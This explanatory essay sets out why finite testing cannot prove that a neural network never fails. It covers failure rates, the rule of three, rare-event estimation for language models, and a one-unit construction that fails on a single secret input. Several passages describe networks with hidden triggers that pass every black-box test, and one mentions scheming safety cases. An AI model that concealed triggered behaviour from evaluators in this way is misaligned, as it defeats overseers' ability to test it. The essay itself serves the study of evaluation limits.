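# Why finite testing cannot establish universal claims about neural network behavior

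## Universal claims, failure rates and what a test can show

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets by working through examples. Nobody writes the rule that the trained network follows, so developers learn how it behaves largely by testing it on inputs and counting the failures. If they find none, they may call the network "safe", meaning either that failures are rare on inputs like the tests or that no input produces a failure. Finitely many tests can support the first claim well, but they usually cannot establish the second on their own. Computer scientists were already arguing about this gap for ordinary programs in the 1960s.

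### The failure set

One example is HCAS, an open-source prototype that uses small neural networks to advise pilots to turn when another aircraft comes too close. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, trained new versions of it at the German Aerospace Center. Each of its 40 networks takes the other aircraft's distance, direction and relative heading as inputs and scores five pieces of advice (turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or carry on). The pilot gets the advice with the highest score. A lookup table holds the correct advice for 32 × 41 × 41 = 53,792 combinations of the three inputs.

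X is the set of inputs under discussion, here the 53,792 combinations, and f(x) is the network's output on input x. A safety property is a rule that classifies every input-output pair as acceptable or unacceptable. For HCAS, a pair is acceptable when the advice matches the table. The *failure set* F contains every x in X for which the pair (x, f(x)) is unacceptable.

"Safe on all inputs" is a definite claim only once someone has chosen the input set X and the rule. Goodfellow and Papernot, in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, point out that engineers must first define the set of legal inputs, and that many ordinary programs, including compilers, have undefined behavior on some inputs. A chatbot has no table to settle disputes, as HCAS does, so someone has to decide which replies count as harmful. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*,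 notes that a stricter judge, who also flags borderline replies, will find a higher harm rate in the same model.

With X and the rule fixed, there are three claims that people easily run together:

- **Existence claim:** some input fails. F has at least one member.
- **Rate claim:** the network fails with probability at most p on inputs drawn from a stated distribution D. In symbols, P(x ∈ F) ≤ p when x is drawn from D.
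- **Universal claim:** no input in X fails. F is empty.

In the better configurations that Christensen and colleagues tried, the networks reproduced at least 97% of the table. Suppose one HCAS network reproduces exactly 97%, and we draw combinations uniformly from the grid. The rate claim with p = 0.03 is then true, but the universal claim is false because the network gives about 1,600 wrong answers. If the network had erred on only one combination, its *failure rate* (the probability that a drawn input lies in F) would have been below 2 in 100,000, and the universal claim would still have been false.

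The universal claim implies a failure rate of zero under every distribution on X, but a failure rate of zero under one distribution does not imply the universal claim, because that distribution may give the failing inputs zero probability. For example, if testers draw only encounters in which the other aircraft is ahead, a network that gives bad advice about aircraft approaching from behind can have a failure rate of zero. A rate claim therefore depends on its distribution, and the *test distribution*, from which the testers draw, may differ from the *deployment distribution*, which produces the inputs in use.

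### Why one failure outweighs any number of passes

If a tester tries an input and it fails, that input belongs to F and the universal claim is false, however many later inputs pass. A *clean result*, in which the tester tries n inputs and all of them pass, shows only that F contains none of those n inputs. For any clean result, we can define a second function g that agrees with f on the n tested inputs and gives an unacceptable output on every other input in X. The tests give the same record for f and g, so the record cannot entail that F is empty.

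This reasoning applies fully to a *black-box test*, one that uses only the network's inputs and outputs, not its weights or internal activity. Srivastava (2026) formalizes the argument in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*. An unsafe network computes a hidden yes-or-no variable from its input and gives the same outputs as a safe network whenever the variable is "no". If no test input switches the variable to "yes", the two networks give identical outputs throughout the test. The construction proves that such a network is possible, but it is not evidence that any particular released network works this way.

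Goodfellow and Papernot point out that a tester who has found n failing inputs knows there are at least n, while an engineer who must give a guarantee wants to know there are at most n. They also say that testing gives only a lower bound on the failure rate, which is too strong when the tests are random draws from the distribution of interest. In that case, finding no failures gives an upper bound on the rate at a stated confidence level.

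Finitely many passes can still yield a universal claim in two ways. One is to test everything. Christensen and colleagues ran each HCAS network on all 53,792 combinations, and each network of a companion system for vertical maneuvers on all 4,053,465 of its combinations. Wherever a network gave the wrong advice, they stored the right advice in a small table that overrides it. Finite testing has thus shown that each network and its table together are correct at every point of the grid. The same researchers also write that no finite test set can certify correctness across the complete input space. That is right about samples but too broad as a general statement, as their own sweep demonstrates. Their guarantee covers only the grid points, and a real aircraft can be at a distance between two of the 32 listed values.

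The other way is to add a premise that links tested inputs to untested ones. Suppose an engineer knows that a network's output never falls as its single input grows, and the safety property requires only that the output stay below some limit. If the network passes a test at the largest allowed input, it will also pass at every smaller one. This conclusion depends mostly on the engineer's knowledge, which did not come from the test.

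### Dijkstra's remark

The best-known statement of the asymmetry comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), "Program testing can be used to show the presence of bugs ..." Dijkstra presented this line, which people often quote alone, as a corollary to an argument about a piece of hardware.

Dijkstra's university owned a computer with a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, about 18 million billion, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but Dijkstra argued that the rest matter because nobody knows in advance which ones the machine will have to do. A programmer who writes "the product" reasons without knowing the particular numbers, which is legitimate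 only if the circuit gets every product right. We need a universal claim because we don't know the future inputs, even though they will be a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

As long as the circuit is a black box, Dijkstra continued, sampling is the only possible check, and it may miss whole classes of critical cases. He concluded that one must stop treating the circuit as a black box. In his lecture *On the reliability of programs*, he explained that analyzing the structure can convince the engineer that if certain cases work, all the others must work too. So the "never" in the famous sentence applies only when the mechanism is a black box and has too many inputs to try. For small cases, the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that testing every input of a function with finitely many inputs does prove it correct.

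Dijkstra gave a shorter version of the remark at a NATO conference on software engineering in 1969. Tony Hoare had just proposed using tests to establish the base cases of a proof by induction, which shows that a property holds in some starting cases and passes from each case to the next. Alan Perlis thought that much of the complexity of programs was spurious, and that a number of well-chosen test cases would test a program completely. The three disagreed about how much effort proofs deserve, but even Perlis needed some insight into the program to choose the right cases.

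Dijkstra's remedy was to have programmers build programs with a structure that people can reason about. A neural network is harder to reason about in this way because training adjusts its weights to reduce errors on examples, without requiring the network to have parts that a person could check one by one.

### When the model samples its outputs

So far, f has given one output for each input. But a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats. The same prompt can therefore produce a harmless reply on one run and a harmful reply on another.

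For such a model, let q(x) be the probability that its output on input x is unacceptable. "Safe on input x" then means that q(x) is at most ε, a small number that the developer must state, and the failure set contains the inputs for which q(x) exceeds ε. Setting ε to zero would normally be too strict, because a model that samples from its full range of tokens gives almost every string of text some tiny probability. Unlike the failure rate, which depends on how inputs are drawn, q(x) describes repeated replies to one fixed input.

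When replies are sampled, a single test shows less, whether the reply is good or bad. If q(x) is 1 in 1,000, ten replies in a row will all be acceptable about 99 times out of 100, so a few good replies do not show that x is outside the failure set. One bad reply does not show that x is inside it either. It proves that q(x) is above zero, which refutes a universal claim with ε = 0 but is only evidence against one with ε = 0.001. Testing every possible prompt once would therefore not be enough to establish a universal claim.

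### Proof and good reason to believe

Tests can give reason to believe a universal claim without proving it. For example, the black-box tool SobolBox samples a network's inputs and searches near the extremes of its outputs for violations of a stated property. Any violation it finds is conclusive, because anyone can run the input again. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) labels the tool's opposite verdict, that the property holds, "high-confidence but unsound", meaning that the verdict can be wrong. By the next edition, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the tool had a mode for binary inputs that never issues this verdict, because a random search cannot prove that a property holds everywhere.

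Dijkstra's claim that only a convincing proof significantly raises confidence in a program looks too strong as a general statement (*The Humble Programmer*, 1972, quoted in Henderson, *The Limits of Type Systems*). Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model, that it produces harm on 1% of prompts or on 0.5%. A clean result on 520 prompts shifts the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of almost 14, which most people would call significant. If the two rates are 1 in 100,000 and half of that, the same result shifts the odds by less than 1%. Both comparisons are between failure rates, and neither includes the hypothesis that no input fails, so evidence can strongly favor one rate over the other and still leave open whether some input fails.

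### The argument in numbered premises

The case against treating a clean result as proof of safety on all inputs has five premises.

1. The evidence consists of finitely many tests.
2. The tests cover a negligible share of the inputs in X.
3. Nothing known about the network carries the results from the tested inputs to the rest.
4. The network will meet untested inputs in use.
5. A single failure may be catastrophic.

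Premises 1 to 4 concern knowledge, and premise 5 concerns stakes. The first three together imply that nobody knows that the failure set is empty. One untested input would be enough for this conclusion, but premise 2 makes a stronger claim, which rules out testing the remaining inputs with a few more tests. Given premise 4, ignorance about the failure set implies ignorance about what will happen in use. Premise 5 explains why someone might find that unacceptable.

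Each of these premises can be denied. A developer who has a mathematical proof about a whole region of inputs has evidence other than tests. The HCAS sweep is a counterexample to the claim that tests always cover a negligible share of inputs. The argument probably depends most on the premise that nothing links tested to untested inputs. That premise is true by construction for someone who has run black-box tests and knows nothing else, but a developer who has the weights and knows how the training went could dispute it.

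Whether the network will act on untested inputs depends on how people use it. A system that refuses every input outside a tested list never will, but one in ordinary use is more likely to. At the NATO conference, Lucas described a compiler error that the product tests had missed and an attempted proof had revealed. When asked how often such obscure errors turn up in practice, he replied that nobody knows, and that this was just the point. Reynolds added that they become more likely to appear with time and wider use.

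The premise about catastrophe is plainly false of many networks. Goodfellow and Papernot accept that tests on naturally occurring inputs are sufficient for traditional applications of machine learning, and they ask for more only where security is at issue. The premise is plausible for HCAS, where wrong advice could turn an aircraft toward the one it should avoid. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which examines Google DeepMind's argument that its models cannot covertly work against their developers, states that systems capable of severe harm typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and that no known method achieves this for conventional safety-critical systems through black-box tests alone. That standard is still a claim about a failure rate, so high stakes do not by themselves create a need for a universal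 claim, although proponents of provably safe AI ask for one. The need is much clearer when an attacker chooses the inputs, because the attacker can search for inputs that cause failure, however rarely random sampling would find them.

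## What a clean test result says about the failure rate

If a network passes every test on inputs drawn at random from a fixed distribution, its failure rate under that distribution is probably low. The tester can use the number of tests to calculate the highest failure rate that has not yet been ruled out.

### The rule of three

If the failure rate is p, each independently drawn test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n tests pass with probability (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 1%, 100 tests all pass about 37% of the time, but 1,000 tests all pass less than once in 20,000 attempts. A clean result on 1,000 tests is therefore strong evidence against a failure rate of 1%.

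Statisticians conventionally rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining rate, p, satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where n is the number of prompts. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, which Kaur traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A clean result on 520 prompts leaves open any rate up to 0.57%, or one in 174.

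The 95% confidence describes the method's error rate. If the true failure rate p is above 3/n, a tester will get a clean result, and so wrongly rule that rate out, at most 5% of the time. The probability that p is below 3/n also depends on how probable the different rates were before the test, so it need not be 95%. The value 3/n is an upper confidence limit rather than an estimate of p, which may be much lower or even zero. For a language model that samples its replies, p is the chance that one reply to one randomly drawn query is unacceptable, so the limit applies to the average of q(x) over the test distribution.

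After 10,000 clean tests, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 can't be ruled out at 95% confidence. A chatbot with that rate and a billion queries a day would fail 300,000 times a day. To lower the limit to one in a billion, a developer needs about three billion clean tests, and the chatbot could still fail about once a day. Each tenfold cut in the limit takes ten times as many tests. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 1.5 times as many, because the limit after 10,000 clean tests rises from 3 to 4.6 in 10,000.

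If the failure rate p is 3/n, where n is the number of test queries, the next n queries will produce three failures on average, and at least one with 95% probability. A model can therefore pass 10,000 test queries and still fail in the next 10,000, and deployment usually involves far more queries than that.

### When the tests are not independent

The formula (1 − p)^n multiplies the probabilities of passing each test, which is valid only if one result does not change the probability of the next. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 prompts made from 100 templates, and all prompts from one template pass or fail together. This amounts to 100 independent tests, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.03%.

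Real benchmarks usually lie between these extremes. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 290 independent ones. The correction is approximate, but correlated prompts certainly provide weaker evidence than independent ones, because positive correlation makes a clean result more likely at any given failure rate.

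The same problem comes up when testers sample several replies to each prompt. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a reply that the judges rated more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five replies per prompt, 1,640 in all, but these were not independent tests, because one of the four prompts led to a bad reply about half the time. Likewise, an expert who sends a hundred probes, each depending on the last reply, has run only one trial.

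The calculation also becomes invalid if a developer trains the model on the prompts it failed and then retests it on those same prompts. The second run may be clean even though the failure rate on new prompts has hardly changed. The rule of three requires a fresh draw of inputs after the last change to the model.

### From a low rate to no failures at all

When X is finite and every input has some probability, a low enough upper bound on the failure rate would prove the universal claim. For the HCAS collision-avoidance networks, a single wrong answer among the 53,792 grid combinations means a failure rate of 1 in 53,792 under uniform sampling. Ruling out that rate at 95% confidence takes about 161,000 random draws without a failure. Testing every combination once would take a third as many tests and give certainty. Random sampling is less efficient for finding a single failure because it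 keeps drawing inputs that have already passed.

When inputs are continuous, a failure rate of exactly zero does not prove that a network never fails, even if the test distribution covers the whole range. For example, the distance to another aircraft can take any value between two limits. If a network gave bad advice only at one exact distance, a random draw from a continuous distribution would land on that distance with probability zero. A digital computer rounds distances to finitely many values, so in practice the probability would be positive, but too small to distinguish from zero with any feasible number of tests.

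### How safety engineers met the limit

Designers of life-critical systems, such as flight controls, have traditionally asked for a failure probability of 10^-7 to 10^-9 on a mission of 1 to 10 hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing software to that standard would take. They noted that software does not wear out. A program is correct or incorrect from the start, and it fails at random only because its inputs arrive at random. The same is true of a trained network with fixed weights.

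A failure probability of 10^-9 over 10 hours means one failure in about 10^10 hours of operation. A tester with a single copy of the system would wait 1.14 million years on average to see it fail. Ten copies running in parallel would reduce the wait to 114,000 years, and 10,000 copies to 114 years. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than this would take about three times as long, with no failures during the test. Butler and Finelli add that the cost of these systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

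The testing time depends on how fast the tester can supply inputs. Butler and Finelli accept that a system that receives one input a day would need only about 1.3 years of testing if each input takes a tenth of a second to test. Flight control software handles about ten inputs a second, so the probability of failure per input must be at most 2.8 × 10^-15, and there is little room to speed up the testing.

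A chatbot is closer to the slow system if the requirement is one failure in a billion queries. The test would take three billion queries, which a service that answers a billion a day handles in three days, so computing power alone does not make it impractical. But all three billion replies also have to be judged. If an automatic judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a million, people have to review 3,000 false alarms, and if it misses half of the harmful replies, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles to 6/n.

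Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to reduce the amount of testing needed. One is to remove bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation standard, and the last bug would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs in the experiment, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

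The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on about 3 inputs in 10^12. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. More careful teams might do better, but a clean test could not show that they had. Suppose each version fails once in 10^5 hours, and two fail together once in 10^7 hours. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and an engineer who inferred independence from that result would put the joint failure rate about a thousand times too low.

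Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, took up the same problem after some civil aviation equipment became subject to a limit of 10^-9 failures per hour. They examined testing, extrapolation from repairs, redundancy and good engineering practice, and found that each could support only limited claims. Combining them allowed stronger claims, but these often fell short of the requirement by several orders of magnitude. In their view, society then had to choose between using such systems with limited confidence, openly setting a lower standard, and not using them.

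In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought that the message of their paper still held after two decades, and that some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor had to fail at most once in 10^9 demands, against once in 10^7 for an earlier plant. They granted that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is correct. They also rejected the fixed limit of 10^-4 or 10^-5 that some readers had attributed to them. What an engineer can show depends on the system and the available evidence, and a few lines of code in a reactor differ greatly from an air traffic control network. If they rewrote the paper, they would put more weight on how confident one is in a claimed failure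 rate, and treat evidence that a program has no faults at all separately.

### How far a clean result should move belief

The rule of three separates the rates a tester can exclude from those that remain. Kaur asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind, which is useful when the answer is neither "excluded" nor "nothing learned". She compares a higher harm rate p_u with a lower one p_s and computes the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the result under the higher rate divided by its probability under the lower rate. For a clean result on n independent prompts, this is

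Λ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n.

Multiplying the odds on the higher rate by Λ gives the new odds. With 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77, so someone who started with even odds should now give the higher rate a probability of about 43%. The odds change far less here than in the earlier comparison of 1% and 0.5%, where they fell by a factor of almost 14.

Kaur defines the *evidential ceiling* of a test as the largest factor by which one result can move the odds within a fixed budget. Suppose a laboratory can run at most 100,000 independent trials, compares each failure rate with one half as large, and wants a clean result to at least halve the odds of the higher rate against the lower. The higher rate must then be at least ln 2/(0.5 × 100,000), or about 1.4 × 10^-5 (roughly one in 72,000). A clean result cannot meet that standard for any rarer harm, however varied the prompts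 are. Kaur does not claim that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because nobody has good figures.

This boundary depends on the number of trials, N, and is about 1.4/N. It has the same form as the rule of three but uses a more lenient standard. A laboratory that could run ten million trials would lower the boundary a hundredfold. A stricter judge would also help by raising the failure rate to be detected.

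Kaur's main target is the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. Her calculations show how often a model with a given harm rate would come through with a clean result:

| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 37% | under 0.1% |
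| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 90% | 37% |

Existing benchmarks are large enough for the harms in the top row. A run of 458 clean prompts cuts the odds that the failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of ten. If deploying an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start out even, Kaur's decision rule requires 915 clean prompts for a rate of 1%, but about 92,000 for a rate of 0.01%. The largest of the eight test suites she examined has 2,100 prompts.

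Kaur also argues that for common harms a clean result can be stronger evidence than one observed failure. With 520 prompts, it is stronger at harm rates above 0.13%, and at a rate of 1% it is 1.4 times as strong. But a model with a 1% harm rate would fail about five of the 520 prompts, so a single failure also favors the lower rate of 0.5%, though less strongly than no failures would. By her formula, the clean result is the stronger of two opposing pieces of evidence only at rates between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

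A more discriminating test may be the most efficient way past the boundary. Suppose a team of attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. A benchmark would need thousands of prompts to do the same at a harm rate of 0.1%. But the team must first measure its success rate on models already known to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report this rate.

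### Making rare failures common

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that people use language models so much that events testers have almost no chance of seeing will occur with appreciable frequency after release. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate rates far below 3/n without running billions of tests. The rule of three assumes that each test is a random draw with a yes-or-no result, so an estimator can improve on it by sampling inputs differently or recording more than pass or fail.

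*Importance sampling* changes how the tester draws prompts. Suppose a model fails only on prompts that contain a certain word, and one prompt in a million contains it. Random sampling would almost never find a failure. The tester can instead build a sample where half of the prompts contain the word, and correct for this by giving each of them a weight of 2 in a million, its true frequency divided by its frequency in the sample. If 50 of 1,000 prompts fail, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.000002/1,000, or one in ten million. The method gives the right answer on average, but someone has to know or find out where the failures are. If a second word also causes failures and the sample never includes it, the estimate will be too low, and the tester won't be able to tell from the results.

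Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such methods on cases where they could check the answers. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial distributions of text, such as random English words. The rare event was the model rating one particular token as the most likely to come next. By running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, they found tokens for which this happens between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They then used each method to estimate these probabilities with only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for the event to appear even once under random sampling in most cases.

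Two of the methods use importance sampling and find promising tokens with the model's gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes in the input. Another, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, records the model's internal activity on each input instead of searching for a failing one. It splits every record into two parts and combines the first part of each with the second part of every other. If the two parts are independent, 65,536 records provide about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many would produce the rare token. Importance sampling did best, followed by Quadratic Logit Decomposition, and both beat random sampling.

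Wu and Hilton remain interested in the second approach because importance sampling needs to find at least one failing input. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse. Finding an input that produces a given code is practically impossible, but we can easily estimate that code's probability by treating the codes as random. The second approach requires an assumption about the network's internal structure, so it is no longer a black-box test.

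The estimates become unreliable for the rarest failures. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that importance sampling often finds no failing input and returns exactly zero, while Quadratic Logit Decomposition tends to estimate too high because the two parts it treats as independent are not really independent. They also criticize Wu and Hilton for adjusting the raw estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which no developer would have in practice. Their own method approaches the rare event through a series of less rare ones. It had lower bias and did better on two of the three models when they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate.

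Researchers know how accurate the estimates are in all these experiments only because they could also run billions of random tests. Butler and Finelli had made the same objection to software reliability models, arguing that a model accurate at moderate failure rates may not be accurate at the rates that matter, and that no feasible experiment can check it there.

### Forecasting the worst query

A forecasting method from Anthropic still draws queries at random but gets more information from each one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures each query's *elicitation probability*, which is the q(x) defined earlier for models that sample their replies. A query with q(x) = 0.001 and one with q(x) = 10^-12 would probably both pass a single test, but the first is a warning. The method has four steps.

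1. Draw m test queries at random and measure q(x) for each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q), which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates the score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring higher.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n. The score there is the forecast for the worst of n queries in deployment.

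The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which gives a straight line. Each time the number of queries grows by a constant factor, −ln q for the worst query then shrinks by a constant factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a q of about one in ten million (−ln q = 16), and the worst of 10,000 has a q of about 1 in 3,000 (−ln q = 8). The forecast for the worst of a million is −ln q = 4, or a q of almost 2%. Even if the model never failed in the tests, the developer should expect a million queries to include one that makes it fail about one time in fifty.

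To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single run to compute. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for forecasting the worst query, including test sets of only 100, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. If these last two figures cover the same forecasts, those that were off by more than a factor of ten were off by a factor of more than a thousand on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

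Testing for one specific sentence misses replies that give the same instructions in other words. In a smaller trial, the researchers sampled up to 500 replies to each query and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The forecasts remained accurate. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The same measurements can be used to calculate the chance of at least one bad reply in a deployment, 1 − ∏(1 − q(x_i)), where q(x_i) is the chance of a bad reply to query x_i. This can be high even when every single query looks safe. If each of 100,000 queries has a q of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one bad reply is about 63%.

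Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, have since developed a way to estimate q(x) that matched ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples, though it requires access to the model's weights. They alter the model's internal activity so that it complies more readily, sample replies from this unsafe version, and weight them by how likely the original model was to give them. Their data also show how little a single reply reveals. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took only its most likely answer, but gave at least one harmful reply to 74% when they sampled 10,000 answers to each.

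Small changes in wording also mattered. For one request about spreading xenophobia, a harmless-looking rephrasing raised the estimated q of another model, Phi-4, from about one in a million to 19%. Angell and colleagues reliably forecast the worst case on new queries, but the task was fairly easy. They randomly split 7,725 rephrasings into 30% for testing and 70% for deployment, so the deployment set was little more than twice as large as the test set, and versions of the same request most likely ended up in both.

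In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of excessively long replies without access to the models' weights. Their method draws random prompts, keeps those with the longest replies, generates similar prompts, and repeats. If it keeps the top tenth three times, and a fifth of the last group exceeds the length limit, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. They obtained estimates with as few as 200 evaluations, including for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method relies on near misses to guide the search. Replies can get longer by degrees, but a model that behaves normally until it meets a secret phrase produces no near misses. Eshra and colleagues also had to construct their own distribution of prompts, and they caution that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often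 the behavior occurs in deployment.

Jones and colleagues aim to predict deployment, so they must assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They suggest drawing the tests from past usage or a trial release, but concede that users may change their habits and attackers may adapt. They also note that their largest deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test set, and that a test set may be too small to reach the part of the distribution where the straight line holds.

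This can go wrong even if the distribution never changes. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) analyzes a case in which a small share ε of inputs belongs to a separate class with its own, possibly much higher, risk. The probability that m test inputs include none of this class while N deployment inputs include at least one is about e^(−mε) × (1 − e^(−Nε)). If one query in 30,000 belongs to the class, this probability is about 92% for 900 test queries and 90,000 deployment queries, the sizes for which Jones and colleagues report their 86%. By the rule of three, 900 queries can rule out only classes that make up more than one query in 300. If the tests miss the class, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and the line through them carries no information about the class that causes the failures.

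## The size of the input space and what counting arguments prove

The rule of three puts an upper limit on the failure rate that depends on the number of tests, not the number of possible inputs. If 10,000 randomly drawn prompts produce no failures, the limit is the same whether there are a million possible prompts or 10^500, much as a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. The number of possible inputs matters when the claim is that none of them fails.

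### Counting the inputs

If a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^100 = 10^500 possible prompts of exactly 100 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. A trillion tests would cover a 10^-488 share of these, and a million times as many would raise that share only to 10^-482. Even at six tokens, there are 10^30 possible prompts. The premise that tests cover a negligible share of the inputs is therefore true of language models.

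The tiny share of prompts that tests cover proves little by itself, however, because most of the 10^500 possible 100-token prompts are gibberish, strings of unrelated word fragments that nobody would type. Suppose that only ten tokens make sense at each position, given the ones before. Then there are 10^100 sensible prompts, and a trillion tests still cover only 10^-88 of them. Leaving out the gibberish also changes the claim, because a claim that a model is safe on all inputs covers gibberish too.

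A more serious problem for counting arguments is that a known regularity can extend a result from a few inputs to many. In the earlier example of a network whose output never falls as its input grows, one test at the largest input was enough for all the smaller ones. Conversely, a tester who tried all but one of the 53,792 combinations in the HCAS table would still not know whether the last one fails. Whether a result extends to untested inputs depends on how they are related to the tested ones, and we can't learn that by counting inputs.

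### A network that fails on one input

The first section defined a function g that agrees with f on every tested input and fails on all the others. A very small network can behave perfectly on every input except one, so g can't be dismissed on the grounds that no network of reasonable size computes anything like it.

The construction uses a single ReLU (rectified linear unit), the standard building block of many networks. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Let the inputs be strings of n bits, x_1 to x_n, and choose one string a as the input that should fail. Write |a| for the number of ones in a. The unit is

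ReLU(Σ(2a_i − 1)x_i − |a| + 1).

The weight 2a_i − 1 is +1 where a has a one and −1 where a has a zero. For three bits and a = 101, the weights are +1, −1 and +1, and the constant is −2 + 1 = −1:

| Input x | x_1 − x_2 + x_3 − 1 | Output of the unit |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | −1 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | −2 | 0 |
| 011 | −1 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **101** | **1** | **1** |
| 110 | −1 | 0 |
| 111 | 0 | 0 |

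This works for inputs of any length. When x equals a, the weighted sum is |a| and the total is 1. Each bit where x differs from a lowers the total by 1, because x either lacks a one that would have added 1 or has an extra one that subtracts 1. The total is therefore 1 minus the number of differing bits, so it is positive only when x = a.

Suppose a network is safe on every n-bit input, meaning that its output stays below some limit. Adding this unit, with a large enough weight on the unit's output, makes the network exceed the limit at a and leaves its output unchanged everywhere else. For 100-bit inputs, the change adds 102 parameters, a negligible number in a network with billions of weights.

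Suppose someone picks a at random and gives a tester black-box access to the network. If the tester lists q different inputs in advance, the list includes a with probability q/2^n. Choosing each input based on earlier results does not improve this chance. Until the tester hits a, every answer matches the safe network's, so the tester learns only that a is not among the inputs already tried. The inputs the tester would try during an unbroken run of passes therefore form a list that could have been written in advance, and the chance of finding a is again at most q/2^n. Randomizing the choice of inputs does not help either, because it only selects one such list at random.

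For n = 100 there are about 1.27 × 10^30 inputs, roughly the number of possible six-token prompts. Trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 4 × 10^13 years, around 3,000 times the age of the universe. A tester who worked at that speed for one year would have a probability of about 2.5 × 10^-14 of finding the failing input.

If k randomly placed inputs fail instead of one, the bound becomes kq/2^n. Since k/2^n is the failure rate under uniform sampling, a large input space makes failures hard to find only by allowing them to be rare. A network that fails on 1% of 10^500 prompts will very likely fail within the first few hundred random tests.

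The bound also depends on the tester seeing only the final output. If the tester could read the unit's total before the ReLU cuts it off at zero, 101 tests would be enough. The tester would start with 100 zeros, change one bit at a time to a one, and note whether the total rises or falls. Someone who could read the weights would need no tests at all, because the sign of each weight gives the corresponding bit of a.

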